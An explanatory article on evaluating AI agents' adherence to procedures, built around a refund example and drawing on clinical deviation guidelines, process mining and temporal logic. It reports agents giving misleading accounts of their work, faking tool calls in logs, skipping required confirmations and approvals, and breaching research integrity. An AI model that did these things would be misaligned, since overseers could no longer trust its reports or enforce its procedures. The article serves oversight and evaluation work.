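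Shin also tested whether people could detect non-compliance from the text alone. Ten volunteers without relevant expertise classified 29 items as genuine, partial or false compliance. Shin excluded one who had information about the tools. The majority of the other nine recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing would probably have identified a few, so the volunteers seem to have leaned towards the other labels. Language models reading the same texts chose the right label 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Automatic scoring of the tool log was at least 95% accurate on a simpler yes-or-no version of the question.

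According to one of the paper's two theorems, no reader of the text alone, human or model, can reliably detect the gap. Write *B* for what the agent did, *Y* for its text, and E[*B* | *Y*] for the average value of *B* given that text. The theorem concerns the remainder,

*D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*],

and concludes that nothing a reader computes from *Y* carries any information about *D*. But the proof assumes that *D* is statistically independent of *Y*, which is nearly the conclusion itself.

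The assumption is also very restrictive for a step that the agent either does (*B* = 1) or doesn't do (*B* = 0). If one text makes compliance 90% likely, *D* is either 0.1 or −0.9. If another makes it 20% likely, *D* is either 0.8 or −0.2. So *D* depends on the text, unless all texts imply the same probability or every text shows for certain whether the agent did the step. The theorem therefore can't establish how much a text reveals, and experiments are needed to measure that. It also doesn't apply to a rater who can read the log.

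Shin is the sole author, and the six models were several generations old by the end of 2026. In the closest newer test, Smyth and colleagues ran 12 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on five file-review tasks. The agents could read the files by any method, so the test isn't an exact replication, but they still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

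Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the team had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The team made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general. The results do support Shin's main practical point, that an evaluator has to look at the log to know how an agent worked.

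### Visible reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and this text may help show whether they carried out steps that leave no tool call, such as considering whether a complaint came in time. But visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It is also often missing from the record. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning entries, and these were probably summaries, since their median length was 40 characters.

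Reasoning is also easy to misread. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compares the decisions that models stated while playing poker with the moves they made. A simple program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions and 22% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. When the models had to put their decision on a separate labelled line, the mismatch rate fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent mismatches arose because the program picked up moves that the model had considered and rejected.

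The shop could similarly have its agent write "eligible: yes" or "eligible: no" in a fixed field. This would make the agent's conclusion easy to find but wouldn't show that it applied the rule correctly. In about a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could interpret, the model stated the right rule and reasonable inputs, then gave a decision that contradicted them. Reasoning can help a rater understand why an agent skipped a step, but a logged call is better evidence that the agent carried out a step.

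### Logs written by the software

The harness writes the log as it executes the calls, so the agent doesn't choose what is recorded, but some of the content still comes from the agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence the agent produced, including its inputs to tools, from evidence the environment returned. It counts a requirement as satisfied only if a specific entry supports it.

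If the agent enters "approved by supervisor" in the payment call, the log proves only that the agent entered those words, not that the supervisor approved the payment. Some agents also keep a to-do list through a tool. When an agent ticks off "get approval", the harness logs a genuine tool call, but the tick, like one on a surgical checklist, doesn't prove that the step was done.

Developers can write such logs in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a run into spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the messages to and from the model are "opt-in", so a log with the default settings doesn't contain the conversation. The shop may have good privacy reasons to keep that default, but then a rater can't judge the customer's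 confirmation in step 5.

The standard also has no obvious place for the version of the refund procedure, so the shop would have to add a field. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the format identifies the agent and its software version, but not who authorised the agent to act or under what constraints. The shop should also record which version of the standard it uses. According to the database company Greptime (2026), the conventions for generative AI were still in development in May 2026, and each of the five releases it lists had changed them. One release replaced the field that names the model's provider, which could break a checker written for older logs.

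A log in the standard format can still lack information that a particular check needs. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used language models to judge three sets of agent runs, partly by whether the agents had followed their own plans. In two of the sets, the logs contained no explicit plans, so the team left out that check. Many of the logs were also too long for the judging model, so the team shortened them by removing repeated messages. An evaluator who shortens logs should keep the originals, in case a rater later needs the removed text.

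Finally, the agent must not be able to edit its log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from a single incident. The harness should write the log outside the agent's workspace, under an account the agent can't use, and allow additions but no changes. For critical steps, the evaluator can compare the log with the records of the systems that did the work. The approval system and the payment provider each keep their own records, so an agent that faked a log entry would have to fake a matching record there too.

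## Classifying deviations

A complete record of a $620 refund may show that the agent paid without a supervisor's approval and left out the case note. Both are deviations, but the shop will care much more about the missing approval. Clinical researchers have a standard way to separate serious deviations from minor ones. Classifications of agent failures vary much more, and many list broken rules and poor work together.

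### Important deviations and the rest

The usual clinical definitions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines. In 2012 ICH clarified its guideline on study reports, E3, by defining a protocol deviation as "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" in the protocol. ICH calls a deviation important if it "might significantly affect" the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the study data, or a participant's rights, safety or well-being.

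The regulations of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) don't define a deviation at all. FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), a draft guidance document, adopts both ICH definitions. In late August 2026, FDA still listed it as a draft that was not for implementation. Even a final version would only make recommendations, but its examples are useful:

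| Important | Other |
|---|---|
| Failing to obtain informed consent | A signed consent form with the participant's initial missing from one page |
| Failing to collect laboratory results that are important for safety | Skipping a test that has no bearing on safety or on an important endpoint |
| Enrolling someone who doesn't meet a key eligibility criterion | Holding a visit slightly outside its scheduled window |

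FDA recommends the word "important" in place of "major", "critical" and "significant", which sponsors have used for the same idea.

The consent example shows that one step can produce both kinds of deviation. The shop should therefore say what counts as failing a critical step, such as the supervisor's approval. For example, an approval for $480 doesn't cover a $620 refund, but an approval for $620 with a misspelt customer name probably does.

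### What counts as a deviation

ICH's definition is broad enough that people can apply it very differently. TransCelerate, a group of drug companies, surveyed people who work with the definition and found that they disagreed about which deviations were important. *Protocol Deviations* (Galuchie, Stewart and Meloni, 2021) sets out the group's response, which includes three tests for whether something is a deviation at all.

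An event must have occurred. If the refund agent's plan leaves out the approval but the agent gets it anyway, there is no deviation.

The event must also relate to the protocol or to a document the protocol refers to. Late training for a trial monitor needs attention, but it isn't a protocol deviation. Neither is a missing signature on a clinic's list of staff duties, an example from FDA, which warns that counting such lapses inflates the number of deviations. Likewise, an agent that is curt with the customer hasn't deviated from the refund procedure, which has no rule about tone.

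Finally, the event counts regardless of fault or circumstance. If a sample tube breaks on its way to the laboratory, that is a deviation even if nobody at the clinic did anything wrong. Raters can therefore establish what happened before considering the cause.

Not every trial applies the last test. *Protocol adherence for continuously titrated interventions in randomized trials* (Lauzier, Adhikari and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot trial in which staff adjusted drugs to keep the blood pressure of patients in shock within a target range. One patient developed a heart-valve problem that required a lower dose. The team wrote an exception into the protocol for the planned larger trial and didn't report the event as a deviation, although under TransCelerate's tests it would have been a deviation with a good reason. The clinical decision was sensible, but leaving such events out of the count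 hides where a protocol is too rigid.

The number of deviations in this trial also depended heavily on the definition. Blood pressure stayed out of range for four consecutive hours 1,502 times. The team treated these as potential deviations only if staff had also failed to adjust the dose properly, which left 94. A committee then judged 19 of the 94 clinically justified under criteria set in advance, leaving 75.

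The unit of counting can also change which group appears to have deviated less. The group with the higher blood-pressure target had fewer deviations per day of treatment than the other group (0.08 against 0.14), but more of its patients had at least one deviation (45% against 34%). The difference in the share of patients could be due to chance.

### Erratic, unwitting and intelligent non-adherence

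Lauzier and colleagues also mention an older classification of non-adherence, from work by Ellis and colleagues (2000) on how patients take medicines. In *erratic* non-adherence, the patient knows what to take but sometimes forgets. In *unwitting* non-adherence, she misunderstands the instructions and thinks she is following them. In *intelligent* non-adherence, she decides to change or stop the treatment, perhaps because of side effects. "Intelligent" here means that she has a reason, whether or not it is a good one.

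The refund agent can fail in similar ways. It may get the approval in seven of ten identical runs and skip it in the other three. It may apply "above $500" to each payment and split the refund in two. Or it may write in its visible reasoning that a supervisor would take too long, and then pay without asking.

These failures probably need different remedies. The shop could prevent occasional lapses by having the payment tool block large refunds that lack an approval, and it could fix a misunderstanding by rewriting the rule. If the agent understands the requirement but skips it to save time, a reminder or a clearer rule probably won't help much.

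Repeating the same case can show that a failure is erratic. If the agent fails every time, it may be misreading the rule or deliberately taking a shortcut. The evaluator can reword the rule more clearly and run the case again. If the deviations disappear, misreading is the more likely explanation, although the new wording may also have made the rule more prominent.

### Classifications built for agents

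Several teams have classified agent failures, each using its own standard of good conduct. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), first posted as ProcBench, looks for defects in the way coding agents work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classifies Reddit complaints about agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sessions in which developers objected to what a coding agent had done. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) looks for breaches of research integrity by agents that carry out scientific studies.

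| Study | How the team made the categories | What it classified | How often some types occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Defined 11 defect types in four categories, with exemptions | 200 cases from three coding benchmarks | Stale or redundant text kept in the model's context, 61% of cases; overlong run, 55%; repeated step, 38% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Read 120 posts, then used a model to look for missing categories in larger samples; 23 categories | 6,623 failures, found by a model in 163,487 posts | Running on without progress, 15.4% of failures; instruction violation, 13.0%; execution deviation, 11.5%; false account of actions, 10.3% |
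| Tang and colleagues | Coded 100 episodes by hand and revised the categories over three rounds; seven main symptoms | 16,118 episodes from 20,574 sessions | Constraint violation, 38.3% of episodes; misread intent, 27.0%; inaccurate self-report, 22.6%; faulty code, 17.8% |
| Siow and colleagues | Drew on their own experience and sample runs, then refined the list while 17 researchers annotated 60 runs; 14 types | 3,964 findings in 300 runs | Misdescribed work, 38.9% of findings; overstated results or contribution, 18.7% |

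These percentages can't be compared because He et al. report shares of cases, while the others report shares of failures already found. An instruction-violation figure of 13.0% therefore doesn't mean that agents violate instructions in 13% of runs.

ProcCtrlBench groups 11 defects into four categories: context management, tool-use efficiency, workflow architecture and tool-ecosystem consistency. None of these defects is in itself a deviation from a set procedure. Most involve wasted effort, and the developer causes some of them, such as inconsistent tool interfaces. For example, a refund agent that opens the same order twice repeats a step but doesn't break a rule. An agent can also deviate without showing any of the 11 defects, for instance by skipping authentication and approval in a short, efficient run.

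The exemptions are still worth copying. Rerunning a test isn't a defect if the agent changed the code in between, and a procedure checklist could similarly list harmless repetitions. The annotators agreed most on what they could see directly in the log. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for repeated steps but only 0.47 for tools that a model has trouble finding or using.

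Mittal's team uses two categories that are closer to procedural deviations. An "instruction violation" is a failure to follow an explicit instruction, and an "execution deviation" is a departure from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user approved. Together they make up about a quarter of the reported failures. The team excluded failures that only reflect limited capability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. But it judged agents by users' expectations, stated or not, so it also counted cases where an agent cost more than the user thought reasonable.

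A single act can also fit several of the 23 categories. If the refund agent pays without approval, it has violated an instruction. It has also taken a consequential step without asking, which Mittal's team calls "under-escalation" (4.2% of failures). If it then tells the customer that a supervisor approved the payment, it has also misrepresented its actions.

Complaints are a poor guide to how often failures occur. When the team showed examples to 73 experienced users, the share who had experienced each type of failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Participants also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, so complaints may under-represent the deviations that matter most. Over the 18 months of posts, the share of reported failures that involved not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%. Agents may have become better at following instructions,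 but complaints about runs that wasted time or money also grew, which would lower the share even if agents had not improved.

Tang's team also misses some deviations, because its data include only episodes in which the developer objected. The team lists constraint violations alongside faulty code, which is usually an error of skill. In 44% of the episodes of misread intent, the developer had left something important out of the request. An agent that guesses wrong about the missing detail may annoy the developer, but it hasn't deviated if no rule covered that detail.

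In RIDAR, the plain procedural breach is "constraint violation", or breaking an explicit limit on something such as data, tools, time or method. Siow's team told the agents they had 24 hours but let runs continue for up to 48 so that overruns would be recorded. Most of the other types are breaches of general research norms, such as claiming an idea is new without searching for earlier work. Skipping that search is a procedural deviation only if the agent's instructions required it.

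Some of these breaches may be mistakes. A citation with the wrong year counts as "citation fabrication", though the agent may have copied it carelessly. In another run, an agent repeated its selection of image models on 40 resamples of the data and reported that the core models had appeared in more than 90% of them. One model had appeared in 38 of the 40, but two others in only 25 and 22. RIDAR labels this "scientific reporting manipulation", whether the agent embellished the result or misread it. That fits TransCelerate's rule about fault, but "false report" would be a better name because "manipulation" implies intent, which nobody has established.

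*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question from a published study but withheld the study's design. It sorted the agents' errors by stage: planning, implementation, execution and conclusion. Most errors came from planning and from drawing conclusions. Since the agents had no prescribed design to follow, a badly planned experiment was an error of skill and not a deviation.

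An error of skill is a deviation when the procedure specifies what the agent got wrong. A clumsily written case note still satisfies step 8 of the refund procedure, but a refund calculated from another order's figures doesn't satisfy step 4, even if the agent was trying to follow it. Lack of skill is therefore one possible cause of a deviation, and a coder should record it as a cause.

### Six questions for a coder

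Labels such as "under-escalation" and "evaluator tampering" combine what the agent did, whether it had permission and whether it told anyone, which a coder can record separately. The arrangement below synthesizes the clinical definitions and the agent studies, and is not a published or validated instrument.

| Question | Possible answers | Rule for the coder |
|---|---|---|
| Which step? | A step number or a forbidden act | For a wrong order, name the step that came too late |
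| What went wrong? | Omission, commission, wrong order, wrong content, false report | Make one entry for each requirement the agent failed |
| How important? | Important, other | Use the list fixed before the runs |
| Authorised? | Yes, no, cannot tell | Answer yes only if someone entitled to waive the step agreed beforehand |
| Disclosed? | Yes, no, partly | Note whom the agent told, and when |
| Likely cause? | Tool or harness, unclear procedure, lack of skill, lapse, deliberate choice, unknown | Cite evidence, or answer "unknown" |

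Deviations can be classified by what went wrong. An omission is a skipped step, such as not checking the customer's identity. A commission is a forbidden act, such as paying the customer twice. "Wrong content" is a step that the agent carried out with the wrong details, such as opening someone else's order.

RIDAR's distinctions help identify false reports. The record may contradict the agent's claim, contain no trace of work the agent said it did, or neither support nor contradict the claim. A coder should code the claim as a false report in the first case, and in the second if the log would have recorded the work. Otherwise, the claim is only unsupported.

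The rule of one entry per requirement is necessary because raters can count different numbers of violations in the same event. In one of the RIDAR runs, an agent used test answers to prepare its test material and then described the test as objective. The human annotators recorded two violations, while the automated detector recorded one that covered both. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its findings that were right with the share of violations it found, was 85.2%. It fell to 72.5% when the type of violation also had to match, partly because of such differences in counting.

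*Authorisation.* Under FDA's draft, an investigator who wants to depart from the protocol for one participant should first get the sponsor's approval and must first get the ethics committee's, unless the departure is urgently needed to remove an immediate hazard. An approved departure, such as enrolling someone above the maximum age, is still a deviation.

A manager with the right authority could waive the supervisor's approval for the refund, but the customer can't, even if she is in a hurry. If the shop wants its agent to act without permission in emergencies, the procedure should define what counts as an emergency.

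*Disclosure.* The RIDAR definitions treat disclosure inconsistently, though for understandable reasons. Altering the program that scores an experiment counts as tampering only if the agent doesn't truthfully disclose it, but changing an experiment's design to favour the result is a violation even when disclosed. Asking about disclosure separately avoids building it into some types of deviation and not others. It also preserves useful information, since a shop can correct a missing approval much sooner if the agent reports it.

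*Cause.* This question comes last because its answers are the least reliable. In a sample of 100 episodes, two researchers on Tang's team agreed 92% of the time on whether an episode had been resolved, but only 65% of the time on its cause. Even a cause they agree on may not explain much. The team attributed 74% of constraint violations to "instruction-following failure", which comes close to restating the violation.

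If there is evidence that several deviations have a common cause, the cause is worth recording. For example, if the harness gave an outdated procedure to 100 runs, the coder will find the same deviation in all of them. All 100 deviations should count, but readers need to know that they came from one mistake.

### Coding three refund runs

In each of the following runs, the customer is entitled to $620 and receives it, so all three count as task successes.

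- **No case note.** The agent completes steps 1 to 7. The case-note tool then returns an error, and the agent stops without trying again or mentioning the problem.
- **No approval.** The agent pays without asking a supervisor. Its case note says only that it issued the refund. The next day a supervisor looks at the order and says that she would have approved it.
- **Late confirmation.** The agent gets the approval and pays. It then writes, "I've refunded $620 to your card. Is that all right?" The customer says yes.

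| | No case note | No approval | Late confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| What went wrong | Omission | Omission | Wrong order |
| Importance | Other | Important | Important |
| Authorised | No | No | No |
| Disclosed | No | No | To the customer, after payment |
| Likely cause | Tool error, and the agent didn't retry | Unknown | Unknown |

The missing note is a deviation even though the tool failed. The shop might reasonably worry more that the agent didn't tell anyone, because a colleague who knew could have written the note by hand.

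In the run without approval, the coder makes one entry, for step 6. Paying was wrong only because the approval was missing, so a second entry for step 7 would count the same failure twice. The supervisor's remark the next day doesn't authorise the payment retrospectively.

If the case note had said "approved by supervisor", the coder would also record a false report as a deviation at step 8. Step 8 isn't critical, but a false statement about an approval could mislead an auditor, so the shop should put such statements on its list of forbidden acts and mark them as important in advance.

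The late confirmation shows why the coding rules need to be precise. One coder could record it under step 7, as a payment made too early. Step 7 isn't critical, so the deviation would no longer count as important. Another coder could call it an omission, because a confirmation after the payment no longer lets the customer object in time. The rule in the table puts it under step 5, which protects the customer's choice.

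### Why possible effects determine importance

Neither of the important deviations in these runs did any harm, since the supervisor would have approved the refund and the customer was happy with the amount. They are still important because another refund handled the same way could have cost the shop money or overridden a customer's wishes. ICH's wording, "might significantly affect", doesn't require actual harm either, so enrolling a patient without consent is an important deviation even if she recovers fully.

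Judging a deviation's importance by its outcome would make the result depend on the choice of test cases. Suppose an agent skips supervisor approval on 100 large refunds, and supervisors would have refused five of them. Counting only the harmful deviations gives five important ones. If the test used 100 other refunds, of which supervisors would have refused 50, the count would be 50 even though the agent behaved the same way. Counting every deviation that could have caused harm gives 100 in both tests.

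Many agent tests use simulated customers and payments, so a deviation can't harm anyone. If importance were judged by actual harm, no deviation in these tests would be important.

Classifying a deviation as important because the run had a bad result also creates a statistical problem. An evaluator may later want to know whether runs with important deviations have worse results. Important deviations and bad results will be associated by definition, so the comparison can't show whether the deviations contributed to the results.

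This approach has a weakness, because almost any deviation might affect something. A missing case note could conceivably lead a colleague to refund the order again. TransCelerate addresses this by identifying the important potential deviations before the protocol is final, and the shop can do the same with its list of critical steps. With a fixed list, raters also avoid a difficult judgement. Tang's two researchers agreed on the severity of the damage in 71% of episodes, and a model matched their final answer in only 64%. If harm occurs, the evaluator should record it separately.

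Minor deviations can become important when they are frequent, and TransCelerate suggests setting thresholds for this in advance. For example, if case notes are missing from a third of refunds, the shop may be unable to investigate complaints. It could decide beforehand to treat missing notes as an important problem if they occur in more than 5% of runs, without changing how each run is coded.

TransCelerate also allows a team to downgrade a deviation from important to non-important. An evaluator who hopes an agent will do well should be wary of doing this. Galuchie and colleagues recommend that someone other than the person who found a deviation confirm its classification. For agents, it would help if this reviewer didn't know which agent produced the run. The reviewer should also remove duplicates, which are common when a program and a person search the same records.

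## Checking records with explicit rules

A program can answer some of a coder's questions from the record of a run. If the shop requires approval before payment, a script can check the order of the two log entries in thousands of runs, and it will always give the same result for the same log. The table lists four kinds of check, from weak to strong.

| Check | In the $620 refund | A faulty run that still passes |
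|---|---|---|
| Did the agent call the tool? | The log contains an approval and a payment | The agent paid first and got the approval afterwards |
| Did it call the tools in the right order? | The approval comes before the payment | The supervisor approved $480 and the agent paid $620 |
| Do the arguments and results satisfy the rule? | The supervisor approved the amount that the agent paid | The agent promises the money by Friday, although no tool gave a date |
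| Does every claim in the answer appear in a tool result? | The payment tool returned the amount and date that the agent gives the customer | The agent doesn't mention a fee that the tool reported |

The last check concerns the agent's messages and not its actions, so an evaluator needs it in addition to the others.

A rule that checks only which tools an agent called can miss serious mistakes. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to set a ticket's priority according to the number of characters in two files. The agent ran the counting tool on the folder's name instead of the files, then happened to choose the right priority. A program that checked only for a call to the counting tool and the correct priority would have passed this run.

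Requiring identical arguments can be too strict. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, also has an intermediate option that requires certain arguments and ignores any others. This suits the payment call, where the order number and amount have to be right but the agent can write anything in an optional comment field.

### Aligning a run with the procedure

Process mining is the study of how organisations work, based on the event logs that their software keeps. One branch of it, conformance checking, compares these logs with the process that the organisation intended. According to Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, the state-of-the-art method is alignment, which here has nothing to do with AI alignment. A program finds the sequence of steps that the procedure allows and that is closest to what the agent did, then goes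 through the two sequences together. There are three kinds of move:

- In a *matched move*, the run and the procedure have the same step.
- A *missing step* is in the procedure but not at that point in the run.
- An *extra step* is in the run but not at that point in the procedure.

Here is the alignment of a refund in which the agent gets the customer's confirmation (step 5) only after paying (step 7):

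| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| **Procedure** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | – | 8 |

If each missing or extra step costs 1 and matched moves are free, this alignment costs 2. *Fitness* turns the cost into a score between 0 and 1:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ worst-case cost)

In the worst case nothing matches, so every required step is missing and every step in the run is extra. *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) describes a run with seven events and a process that requires at least three. The worst case has 10 mismatches and the best alignment has 3, so the fitness is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. For the $620 refund, the number of mismatches in the worst case is 8 plus the number of steps in the run.

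| Run | Cost | Worst case | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case note | 1 | 8 + 7 = 15 | 0.93 |
| No supervisor's approval | 1 | 8 + 7 = 15 | 0.93 |
| No confirmation at all | 1 | 8 + 7 = 15 | 0.93 |
| Confirmation after the refund | 2 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 0.875 |
| Order opened twice, otherwise perfect | 1 | 8 + 9 = 17 | 0.94 |

Skipping the approval lowers the score no more than skipping the case note, and barely more than opening the order a second time, which is harmless. A late confirmation scores worse than none, because the program counts the misplaced step once as missing and once as extra. An agent that had already paid without asking could therefore score higher by never asking than by asking late. Unweighted fitness measures how far a run's sequence is from an allowed one, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and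 van der Aalst, 2026) notes that penalties can vary by step for this reason, though someone then has to choose them.

An alignment doesn't always identify the faulty step either. The procedure also allows the approval (step 6) to come before the confirmation (step 5), so the program can compare the same run with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, 7, 8. That alignment also scores 2, but it matches the confirmation and marks the payment (step 7) as misplaced. The program could return either alignment, so the evaluator still needs the coding rule to name the step that came too late.

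The program should align the run only with the steps that apply to the case. A diagram of the whole refund procedure would include a path without an approval, for refunds of $500 or less. If the program could choose any path, it would align the $620 run, which has no approval, with that path and give the run a perfect score.

Computing the best alignment can take a long time for complicated processes. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is NP-complete even for some simple classes of process, so no known method is fast in every case. The computation is easy for short procedures like the refund, in which each step occurs only once.

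### Shortcuts in a payment system

*Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler measure based on the same ideas. They studied a payment system in which several agents hand control to one another, and compared the handoffs in each run with those expected under the procedure. *Transition recall* is the share of expected handoffs that occurred, and *transition precision* is the share of actual handoffs that were expected. The score is the harmonic mean of the two.

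They tested 18 models on 1,000 requests, five times each, for 90,000 runs in all. A quarter of the requests were for payments. The expected path for a payment has ten handoffs, including a return to an agent that asks the user to confirm. Eight models followed this path every time, but the other ten sometimes skipped the confirmation, typically when the user wrote something direct such as "Process my payment". A run that skips the confirmation contains eight of the ten expected handoffs and no others, so its recall is 80%, its precision 100% and its score 88.9%.

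Task success did not reveal these shortcuts because the payments were correct. Four of the ten models, including GPT-4.1, completed every payment and got a perfect score on an older measure of handoffs.

Models differed widely in how often they took the shortcut, though Huang and colleagues call it systematic. Each shortcut lowers a run's score by 11.1 points, so GPT-4.1, which averaged 99.96% on payments, must have taken it in about 0.4% of runs, or four or five out of 1,250. Qwen2.5 7B completed 53% of its payments and averaged 48%, so it must have taken the shortcut in at least 49% of runs, which is nearly all the payments it completed. The number of runs without a confirmation would be easier to interpret than an average score, which obscures this difference.

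Counting handoffs can also fail to detect steps done in the wrong order. Suppose a coordinator should send the customer to a confirmation agent and then to a payment agent, getting control back after each. If it sends her to the payment agent first, the run contains the same four handoffs and still scores 100%.

In other cases, the measure penalises an order that the procedure allows. The refund agent, for example, is allowed to get the approval before the confirmation. But if the reference is steps 1 to 8 in numerical order, a run that does so has only four of the seven expected transitions and scores 57%, the same as the run that asks for confirmation after paying.

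### Writing a rule in temporal logic

An evaluator can avoid both problems by stating only the order that matters. Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic: **G** means "always", **F** means "now or later", and **U** means "until". With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the rule that confirmation precedes the refund is

(¬*refund* **U** *confirm*) ∨ **G** ¬*refund*

Under this formula, the agent must either wait for the customer to confirm before making a refund or never make one. The late confirmation violates the formula, but the approval can come before or after the confirmation. Without the second option, an agent that correctly refused to refund an ineligible order would violate the rule because the customer never confirmed a refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same pattern for a rule that a refund must follow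 a policy check.

Small changes in a formula can reverse its meaning. The formula **G**(*refund* → **F** *confirm*) looks similar but requires a confirmation at the time of the refund or afterwards. It would pass the run with the late confirmation and fail the correct run.

The original formula also passes an agent that confirms $480 but refunds $620, and one that confirms once but refunds twice. The evaluator can catch the first error by applying the rule separately to each amount *x* in the log, so that a refund of *x* requires an earlier confirmation of *x*. Catching the second error requires another rule that allows only one refund.

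A program can't check some rules until the run is over. An agent that hasn't written a required case note may still write it before it stops, so Xiao and colleagues keep such requirements pending and judge them at the end. The harness should record when and why each run ended, so that nobody mistakes a log that broke off for a finished run. If the agent pays without a confirmation, however, nothing it does later can repair the violation, so a program could block the payment before the tool executes it.

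### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, combine many such rules into one compliance score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules ÷ total weight of all the rules)

The rules fall into six layers. The table lists them, along with how often the agents passed each layer's checks without any enforcement, from the worst of seven models to the best.

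| Layer | What the rules check | Weight per rule | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent took the right branch and not the forbidden one | 2.0 | 65–100% |
| 2. Given arguments | The agent used the values in its instructions | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| 3. Whole sequence | All the required calls occurred in the reference order | 4.0 | 11–69% |
| 4. Order of pairs | One particular call came before another | 3.0 | 14–81% |
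| 5. Counts | The agent called each tool the right number of times | 3.0 | 86–98% |
| 6. Exact arguments | All arguments were right, including values from earlier results | 1.0 | 68–100% |

Exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic error can make every later value wrong. The weights don't similarly limit the penalty for order errors, so one misplaced call can lose points under both the whole-sequence rule and a rule about pairs. If the refund had one rule from each layer, the late confirmation would lose 7 of the 14.5 points, for a score of 0.52, compared with 0.875 for fitness. Both scores are hard to interpret without the rules and weights used to calculate them.

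The benchmark has 12 procedure templates, such as repeating a call until a total reaches a target, or treating even and odd items in a list differently. Each has five levels of difficulty, and the longest tasks need 50 calls. The tools have names like "tool_a" and only do arithmetic, so a model can't guess the procedure from what it knows about the subject. A script carries out each procedure correctly, and the rules come from its log. Elkoussy and Perez ran each model 360 times in each of three settings.

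Every model did worst on the whole-sequence layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the right answer in 94% of runs but passed this check in only 15%. Qwen3-Next-80B passed it more often than any other model, at 69%, but answered correctly only 43% of the time.

The low pass rates partly reflect how strict the check is, since a single missing or misplaced call is enough to fail a run of 50. Some models also made several calls at once when the procedure listed them one after another. In some templates the agent applies the same tool to every item in a list, and the order of the items needn't affect the answer, so the owner of a real procedure might not mind if an agent processed them in parallel. The results show that the agents often departed from the reference order, but not how often this would matter.

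In the other two settings, a program checked each call before the tool executed it. Under "block-and-warn", it blocked calls that broke a rule and warned the agent, which could insist by immediately repeating the identical call. Average compliance rose for five of the seven models. Accuracy fell for five of the seven in the detailed results, although Elkoussy and Perez write that this setting improves accuracy for most models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy dropped from 94% to 71%. Average accuracy across the models rose by two points only because the other two improved a great deal. Under the stricter setting, which ended a run after repeated violations, three models complied less than they did with no enforcement.

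The score can also serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based half on compliance, a quarter on the correctness of the answer and a quarter on similarity to the reference log. The model's compliance on the benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its accuracy from 13% to 57%. Because training also rewarded correct answers, the experiment can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from following the procedure.

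These procedures are also easier to check than most real ones. The tools never fail, the arguments are unambiguous, and the rules come automatically from a correct log. For a real procedure, someone has to write the rules, and a mistake in a rule would lower the scores of agents that followed the procedure correctly.

### Checking an answer against the tool results

In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez tested whether a program can determine if an agent's log supports its answer. They asked three models, which could list folders and read files, where specific functions and classes were defined in 16 open-source Python projects. The program extracted every file path, function name and other identifier from the answer, and passed the answer if all of them appeared in files the agent had read.

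The program passed 20.9% of answers in 1,917 runs. A model judge that saw the tool log considered 6.4% of them fully supported. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but they would have agreed on about 75% if each had passed the same share of answers at random, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez infer that an answer must pass the program's check for the judge to rate it as supported, but that passing is not sufficient. Their figures contradict this. They imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both the program and the judge, so the program failed around 60% of the answers that the judge rated as supported.

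The judge could accept evidence from any tool result, while the program ignored folder listings. An agent that found the right path in a listing but didn't open the file would fail the program's check.

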